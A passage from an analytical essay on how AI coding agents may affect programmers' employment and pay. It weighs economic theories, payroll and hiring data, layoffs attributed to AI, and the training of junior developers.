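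Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus effect. The agent could write code at 42% of the programmer's quality without lowering the total. The example overstates the benefit of automation, because three more hours of thinking rarely make a decision a third better, and checking the agent's code would take some of that time. But some gain is still plausible. A programmer who no longer has to write the export button can spend longer finding out what the finance department needs, which makes each hour of their work more valuable and can raise their pay.

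The benefit lasts only while some important tasks remain for workers to do. Imas supposes that automating a task costs a company $10 million. If the worker still has 19 other tasks, the company must keep paying them. If the task is the worker's last, automating it saves the entire salary, so the company has a much stronger reason to pay for the automation. One reader of the article concludes that workers in such jobs may become steadily more valuable until companies suddenly stop needing them.

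*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds a different reason to expect automation to advance in jumps. Automating one step is more valuable when the steps next to it can be automated too. If an agent writes the export button but a person has to test it, the agent must hand the work over after every change. Once the agent can press the button and open the file itself, it can write and test without stopping. Better agents may therefore change little for a while and then take over several tasks at once, so rising pay for programmers wouldn't show that their jobs are safe.

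### Whether agents remove the hard part or the easy part

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that the effect on pay depends on which tasks disappear. They compare two office jobs that computers changed a great deal between 1980 and 2018.

| | Tasks that computers mostly took over | Number employed in the US | Typical hourly pay after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Simpler ones, such as basic bookkeeping | 1.62 million → 1.11 million | $13.07 → $18.17 |
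| Inventory clerks | Harder ones, such as flagging prices below an official minimum | 0.54 million → 1.48 million | $14.30 → $12.43 |

The accounting clerks who remained spent more of their time solving problems that required training. Fewer people could do the job, and it paid better. Inventory clerks were left with counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can do, so more people entered the job and pay fell. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, who once needed to know the streets. Satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary, which led to more drivers on lower pay.

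Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured the expertise a task requires by how rare and specialised the words in its official description are. When the expertise an occupation required rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, its pay rose by about 2% and its employment fell by about 5% relative to other occupations, after adjusting for changes in the number of tasks.

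Their theory assumes that ε is above 1, so that higher productivity doesn't itself destroy jobs. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for the simpler reason that companies had all the bookkeeping they wanted. The theory also assumes that some tasks always stay with people. It doesn't fit telephone operators, whose numbers fell dramatically.

The theory's prediction for programmers depends on whether writing code was the hard part of their job. It took years to learn, and for many people it was the barrier to entering the profession. If agents have removed that barrier, programmers resemble taxi drivers, and the theory predicts that more people will make software for lower pay. Anthropic's usage data somewhat supports this view, since people outside software jobs succeeded at producing code almost as often as people in them.

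Most evidence from employers suggests weaker demand for at least some people who write software. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts programmers, who mainly write code to other people's plans, separately from software engineers, who do more of the planning and checking. Narayanan and Kapoor note that programmers earn less and that their numbers were shrinking long before AI agents. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that companies that adopted GitHub Copilot hired fewer junior software engineers and chose more highly qualified people for senior positions. That looks more like what happened to accounting clerks. But the study's data end in June 2025 and mostly concern a tool that suggested code and answered questions.

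Each pattern could hold in a different part of the profession. Typing code was probably never the hard part of maintaining a bank's payment system, but it may have been most of what small shops paid for when they hired someone to adjust their websites.

Differences in pay among programmers could also grow. Paxton (2026), in *What Remains of Software Engineering*, divides the work into taste (recognising what is good), judgement (choosing which problems to solve) and execution. Paxton expects taste and judgement to become more valuable as agents take over execution, and says the gap between good and poor engineers has never seemed wider. If the pay premium for experienced engineers shrank as agents improved, that would count against Paxton's prediction.

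### Whether deciding and delivering will stay with people

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed argument that programmers will keep their jobs. They compare software work to a sandwich. The top layer is deciding what to build, the middle is executing the plan, and the bottom is delivering the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and answering for it when it fails. People need to understand the code and the business to do the outer layers well. AI has compressed the middle layer, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models alone won't remove the other two.

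Their main evidence is again *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which found that agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. This suggests that something other than writing code was holding teams back. They also draw on *No Silver Bullet*, a 40-year-old essay by the software engineer Fred Brooks. Brooks distinguished the difficulty caused by clumsy tools from the difficulty of working out exactly what a program should do. Better tools remove only the first kind, so he doubted that any of them could make programmers ten times as productive. The formula for A also rules out a tenfold gain if working out what to build takes more than a tenth of the time.

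Narayanan and Kapoor accept that agents will make more of the decisions. But once every company can hand a decision to an agent, making it well no longer gives any of them an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. Even if agents become reliable enough to work alone, society can use law and professional norms to keep a person accountable for delivery. The engineer would become something like a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

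The 30% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because each release may contain more than it used to. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI also already leaves much of the bottom layer to agents. Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor call delivery may therefore be a problem of capability after all.

Accountability is harder to automate, since a customer who loses money will want a person or a company to answer for it. But that requires only that somebody be responsible, and one engineer might answer for ten times as much software as before. The number of engineers would then again depend on demand for software. If companies began to release payment or medical software that no engineer had examined, and it failed no more often than before, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

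### If agents take over the whole process

Voss assumes the opposite. Agents already write code well but are still mediocre at most of the work that follows, and Voss sees nothing that will keep them mediocre. Voss expects them to take over reviewing and maintaining code soon, and then putting it into service and making it handle more users. People may still decide what to build, define what counts as good, and make programs pleasant to use, though Voss is least sure about the last of these.

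Yet Voss expects software developers to thrive over the next ten years, because the world's need for software is unlimited. Voss predicts that they will become "product engineers" who work out what people want.

Voss's second assumption doesn't support that conclusion by itself. The conclusion requires the much stronger claim that demand grows faster than productivity. In the simple model with ε at 0.5, the amount of software people buy grows without limit as the price falls, but programmers' hours still shrink. High pay, which Voss offers as evidence of nearly infinite demand, shows that programmers are scarce at today's prices, but not what would happen if software cost a tenth as much.

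Programmers' hours could rise or fall more on Voss's view than on Narayanan and Kapoor's. Suppose deciding what to build takes 10% of the week and agents do everything else instantly, so that A is 10. Programmers' hours then fall by 68% if ε is 0.5 and more than triple if ε is 1.5.

Total spending on software would help to test this, because in the simple model it changes by the same factor as programmers' hours, A^(ε − 1). If software became much cheaper and total spending on it fell, that would be strong evidence against Voss's optimism. If agents kept getting better at writing code for several years but people still spent as long reviewing and repairing it, the claim that agents will take over the whole process would look wrong.

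### The case for a smaller profession

Lerner (2026), in *Do programmers have a future?*, describes the pessimists' concern that if one programmer can do the work of ten, companies have no reason to keep the other nine. Lerner, who teaches programming, thinks large software companies may need only 50 people, or even 10, for work that used to take 500, and that many of the lost jobs won't come back soon.

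The theories above strengthen this case. Demand for cloth, steel and cars eventually stopped growing fast enough to protect jobs, and Bessen warned that the same could happen to services beyond the next couple of decades. The remaining tasks could also be automated all at once. Even if the profession survives, its current members may not do well. Rutt thinks total employment may rise, but points out that someone who writes careful code may not be good at specifying work and auditing what an agent produces.

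Lerner is still optimistic about the long run, because agents make it affordable for every organisation to have software designed for its own needs. A person still has to direct the agents, so each organisation will need a programmer at least part of the time. But if a team of 500 shrinks to 50, then 900 organisations must each hire a half-time programmer to make up for the 450 lost jobs. There are far more than 900 small organisations for every large software team, but many of them may not want to pay a programmer.

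Lerner compares programming to accounting, observing that accountants are doing fine even though spreadsheets let every company keep its own books. Autor and Thompson report that pay for accounting clerks rose but almost a third of their jobs disappeared, which makes the comparison less comforting.

The prediction that the profession will shrink would be wrong if the number of people employed to make software, across all kinds of organisation, kept growing for years while each produced much more. A change in employment at technology companies alone would neither confirm nor refute the prediction, because Lerner expects the work to move to other organisations.

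### People who never hire a programmer

All these forecasts assume that people who want more software will employ a programmer, either directly or through a company that sells software. Turner made the Bluesky button with Claude instead. No programmer lost work, because Turner would almost certainly not have hired one to add a button to a website. But when a department builds its own screen recorder and cancels its subscription to a commercial one, the company that employed programmers to make that product loses income.

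If A is 1.47 and ε is 1.5, programmers get 21% more hours of work. That gain disappears if people who aren't programmers do only about 18% of the total work themselves.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) lists the costs of building a tool instead of buying one. The customer has to pay for writing the tool, checking it, moving existing data to it, hosting it, maintaining it and dealing with any failures. Suppose a department pays $300 a month for a tool, or $10,800 over three years, and an agent could build a replacement for $500. Checking the replacement costs $1,000, hosting costs $50 a month, maintenance takes two hours a month at $100 an hour, and there is a 5% chance of a failure that costs $20,000. The expected cost over three years is $11,500, so the department should keep its subscription. Making the agent free would save only $500, while halving the maintenance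 would save $3,600 and make building cheaper than subscribing. If a programmer does that maintenance, building the tool also creates some work for programmers.

So far there is more evidence that organisations are building their own software than that they are cancelling purchases. In a McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because agents let it build the same thing in-house. Nobody checked whether the tools worked or how much money was involved. Of the 13,338 Stack Overflow survey respondents who build software in-house, 77.3% made small scripts and only 18.6% were replacing something from a paid supplier.

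US investment figures show no shift from buying software to building it in-house. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that organisations built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. These figures could miss a real change, because statisticians value in-house software by what its developers earn. A tool that an accountant makes with an AI agent in an afternoon may not be counted at all.

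Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people without software skills won't take over much of programmers' work. The inventors of FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, programming languages from the early decades of computing, hoped to let ordinary people do without programmers. That never happened, because the hard part was making good decisions and taking responsibility for them. This history is a good reason to doubt that AI will replace programmers' skills, but those languages required exact instructions, while an agent accepts ordinary English and can fix many of its own mistakes.

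Malo and colleagues propose dates by which the evidence should be clearer. By 2028, comparable surveys should show whether more than 18.6% of in-house builders are replacing paid suppliers. By 2031, the companies most exposed to this competition should be cutting prices or losing revenue relative to companies whose products are harder to copy. If agents have kept improving and the exposed companies are doing neither, their customers were probably paying more for reliability and support than for the code.

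## What employment records show so far

Nobody has a good estimate of how much more software people will buy as it gets cheaper, so theory alone isn't enough to predict whether programmers will have more work or less. Payroll records, job advertisements and layoff notices are more direct evidence for the years they cover. If AI is reducing demand for programmers, beginners should be affected first, because employers often give them the small, well-specified tasks that agents do best.

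### The gap among young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover enough people to track 23-year-olds in a particular occupation from month to month, while national surveys reach too few.

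The researchers divided occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle take over or speed up. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service representatives, while the least exposed includes plumbers and cleaners.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, they would have had 110 young workers at the end for every 100 at the start, instead of 89. That 19% shortfall is the widely quoted gap, and roughly half of it comes from growth in the other occupations.

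Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

The gap arose because employers hired fewer new people, not because they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones.

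Employment also seems to depend on how people in an occupation use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work through a task with the model. Young people's employment fell in the occupations where handing over tasks was most common, but not in those where collaboration was most common. Giving a coding agent a feature to build is clearly handing over a whole task.

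### Developers, by age

The 19% gap covers exposed jobs as a whole, not just programming. It hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations, so it must be common in other exposed jobs too.

The first version of their study, from August 2025, reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. The researchers' lab, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, now updates the data every month. In October 2026, it still reported large declines since November 2022 for the youngest developers, modest declines for the next-youngest groups, and growth for the rest.

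Total employment of people who write code has held up better. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites a March 2026 Federal Reserve paper which found that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly than before. It also cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that job postings for software developers grew faster over the past year than those for other occupations.

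Job advertisements are weaker evidence than hires. AI makes them easy to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers now post more jobs with less intention of filling them. Even after a year of fast growth, the number of advertisements may still be below its level during the pandemic hiring boom.

Together, these sources suggest that the number of experienced developers at companies has risen since 2022, while the number of beginners has fallen sharply. That fits Raymond and Dillon's finding that companies with GitHub Copilot hired fewer junior engineers.

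Pay has changed much less than employment. Across the ADP sample, young workers' starting salaries had no clear relationship with exposure to AI. Developers were a slight exception. After 2022, pay grew somewhat faster for those aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, although the difference later shrank. This is only weak evidence against Paxton's prediction that employers will pay increasingly more for experience, because young developers' average pay would rise without any raises if companies mainly stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners. The figures also leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of an experienced engineer's income.

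### Whether AI caused the gap

Several changes other than AI could each have reduced the hiring of young people. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Many jobs exposed to AI also became remote, which makes it harder for beginners to learn from colleagues.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table uses a slightly different measure from the 19% figure. It shows how many percentage points lower young people's job growth was in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group.

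| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here. The occupations they affect most, such as building work, tend to have little exposure to AI. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same researchers argue that rates poorly explain a decline concentrated among beginners. However, their measure of sensitivity to rates dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

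Adjusting for education makes a big difference, and after all three adjustments, what remains could be due to chance. Education could matter for two reasons, which the data can't separate. If AI is good at replacing textbook knowledge, it would affect graduates' jobs in particular, and adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the adjustment correctly removes an effect that AI didn't cause.

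The pandemic boom explains some of the decline, but not all. Jobs for young people in the most exposed group grew unusually fast relative to the least exposed group until mid-2020, but that relative gain had disappeared by November 2022. If employers had only been correcting earlier over-hiring, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years.

This argument is less convincing for developers than for young workers in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that the overall pattern holds when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, but that test can't rule out over-hiring as the reason employment fell among young developers. A change in US tax law in 2022 also stopped companies from immediately deducting software development costs, which made new programmers more expensive to employ. Although AI does programmers' work better than any other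 group's, the fall in their hiring also has the most other possible explanations.

Remote work is the most disputed explanation. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Lambert and Schindler of 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. The effect of AI largely disappeared once they accounted for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and found that exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and judged seniority by job role, whereas the payroll study used age.

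Studies that compare companies that use AI with companies that don't also disagree. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises two of them. In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted AI, relative to those that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but it was unrelated to whether an employer encouraged the use of AI.

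The timing also raises doubts about coding agents as the main cause. The language models of 2022 could do little of a programmer's job. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with its fullest set of adjustments, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and other causes probably explain the earlier ones. The gap grew by an average of 5.6 points a year until it reached 15% in July 2025, then by another four points over the next 11 months, or about 4.4 points a year. Coding agents improved greatly and spread widely during those 11 months, yet the gap did not widen faster. Employers may take longer than that to change their hiring plans, so the agents' full effect may not have appeared yet.

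ADP's clients are also not typical of American employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the shortfall in the most exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the payroll data. In a large government survey it was only 2.2 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The two figures are much closer in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points respectively. Many programmers work in those industries, so the payroll data may be a better guide to their prospects than to young people's prospects in general.

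### France and Canada

France has a similar pattern in hiring. According to Banque de France's *Generative AI*, permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with much of the work than in other occupations. Fewer contracts have ended too. But companies that use AI intensively do not have noticeably different numbers of employees from other companies, so there is no sign yet that they need fewer people overall.

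The Canadian evidence points more clearly to other causes. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* reports that growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49. It was also weaker for people without a degree, who are less likely to hold the office jobs that AI affects most.

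*The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the deterioration in Canada's youth job market since early 2023 was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers work as programmers or accountants, so AI is unlikely to be the main reason. A newer Statistics Canada study reached a similar conclusion in November, according to the MoneySense headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

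Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, however, mentions other research by the organisation in which Canadian employers reported being more likely to reduce junior roles because of AI. Cuts to junior programming jobs might not show in the national figures for young Canadians, because programmers are a small part of all workers under 30.

### Layoffs that companies blamed on AI

News of layoffs has probably done more than payroll data to convince people that AI is replacing programmers. Narayanan and Kapoor examined three prominent cases from 2026, at Block (which makes the payment service Cash App), Snap (which runs the messaging service Snapchat), and Intuit (which sells tax and accounting software).

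| Company | Jobs cut | What the company said | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 4,000 in February | Founder Jack Dorsey said AI made smaller, flatter teams possible | Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure |
| Snap | About 1,000 in April | Chief executive Evan Spiegel mainly cited AI, and said it generated 65% of new code | An activist investor had demanded cost cuts, and Snap had lost money every year since 2017 |
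| Intuit | About 3,000 in May | The chief executive said none of the cuts had to do with AI | Intuit announced deals with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, and news reports linked them to the cuts |

Employees at Block disputed Dorsey's account. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on the Cash App team, wrote that the company had pushed AI on everyone but that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity". She left despite being offered a 75% raise to stay.

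About 150 of the jobs Snap cut were in its augmented reality division, across many kinds of role. This is the best evidence on whether agents had taken over programming there, because if they had, programmers throughout the company should have been at risk.

Intuit's chief executive said the company was removing management layers and jobs that mostly involved coordination. Journalists, not the company, attributed the cuts to AI.

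Narayanan and Kapoor call the first two cases "AI washing", or presenting ordinary cost cuts as a result of AI. In one survey they cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because people received it better than financial trouble. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, also says companies sometimes use AI to hide other reasons for their decisions. Still, financial pressure and AI can both contribute to the same decision. A company that needs to save money may cut more jobs if its managers believe that agents can do the work.

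Managers seem to act on that belief before they have evidence for it. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, published by *Harvard Business Review*, 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made smaller ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. Workers laid off in anticipation of AI are no better off than those replaced by a working system. But because these layoffs are based on executives' expectations, they are weak evidence of what agents can do.

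AI plays a much smaller role in employers' legal filings. In March 2025, New York began asking companies that file notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if AI was a reason. More than 160 companies filed in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked the box, for 46 of the about 25,000 workers (0.2%) covered by all the notices.

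In public announcements, however, companies increasingly cite AI as a reason for layoffs, according to SIEPR. Neither the announcements nor the filings measure how many jobs AI replaced. A company may exaggerate AI's role in public to persuade investors that it is ahead in AI. The same company may prefer not to tell the state that it replaced people with software, so New York's figure may be too low.

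### Why hiring is a better signal than dismissals

A company that needs fewer programmers can stop replacing those who leave instead of dismissing anyone. If it has 100 programmers and a tenth of them leave each year, it will have 90 after one year and 81 after two, without filing a layoff notice or attracting news coverage.

Companies have good reasons to hire fewer people rather than dismiss staff. Dismissals require severance pay and damage morale, and the company may have to rehire if the agents perform worse than expected. Narayanan and Kapoor add that experienced employees have unwritten knowledge of the company and its code that people need to use AI well. Reducing hiring instead of dismissing these employees lets the company keep that knowledge.

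Research in several countries supports the argument that AI affects hiring more than layoffs. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more difficulty finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while people already working in those occupations left or lost their jobs about as often as other workers. Human resources executives cited by SIEPR say that AI's influence is easier to see in merged roles and unfilled positions than in layoffs.

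Hiring figures can also make a slowdown caused by rising interest rates look like an effect of AI. Any general slowdown in hiring hurts people who are just starting out, because they have no job to hold on to. It may hurt them most in occupations exposed to AI, since many of these require a degree and so hire most of their new workers at 22 or older. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, so a general slowdown is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

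### Who will learn to check the agents' work

The simple work beginners do has traditionally covered part of the cost of training them. Suppose a junior programmer costs a company $100,000 a year, including the time of the colleagues who help, and produces work worth $80,000. After two years, the company has spent $40,000 on training. If the programmer's work is then worth $30,000 a year more than their pay, the company recovers its money in 16 months.

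Now suppose an agent can do the same simple work for $10,000. The junior's output is then worth only that much to the company. Two years of training now cost $180,000, which would take six years to recover, and the programmer may well have moved to a competitor by then. Each company does better by hiring people someone else has trained, but if they all do that, nobody trains the next generation.

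The payroll data are consistent with this but don't prove it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and working with others. Beginners' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Hashimoto used tacit knowledge when he saw that the structure of a working backend would cause trouble later and threw it out.

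Even beginners who find jobs may learn less if an AI writes their code. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study. They asked 52 mostly junior developers who didn't know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, to complete two tasks with it. Half of them, chosen at random, were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the correct code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

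The developers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people also need to find faults in an agent's code. The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, so on average they learned a good deal less and saved little or no time.

Scores varied widely with how developers used the assistant. Those who relied on it to write or debug their code generally scored below 40%. Those who asked it to explain the code, or who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65% or more. The developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. They took the quiz right after the tasks, and nobody knows whether the gap would persist over months of work. The assistant answered questions in a side panel, whereas a coding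 agent can finish the whole task without the developer reading any code, which leaves even less opportunity to learn.

Faster work doesn't make up for this. Experiments reviewed by SIEPR often found that AI helps inexperienced workers most, including a trial in which programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a task 56% sooner. But such results don't show whether people can tell when the tool is wrong. In another study in the review, small-business owners in Kenya received an AI adviser. The weaker ones earned less than similar owners without it, because they were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business.

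A shortage of experienced reviewers is not inevitable. Agents may become good enough to check one another's work before a shortage develops, and companies that still need reviewers could pay to train them, as they do in other skilled jobs. Someone who starts work in 2026 might be ready to take responsibility for a payment system in the early 2030s, so companies have to decide whether to train beginners years before they know how good agents will be. In the meantime, the number of experienced developers can keep growing even as fewer people join the profession. An early sign of a shortage would be pay rising faster for experienced developers than for beginners, which has not happened in the ADP data.
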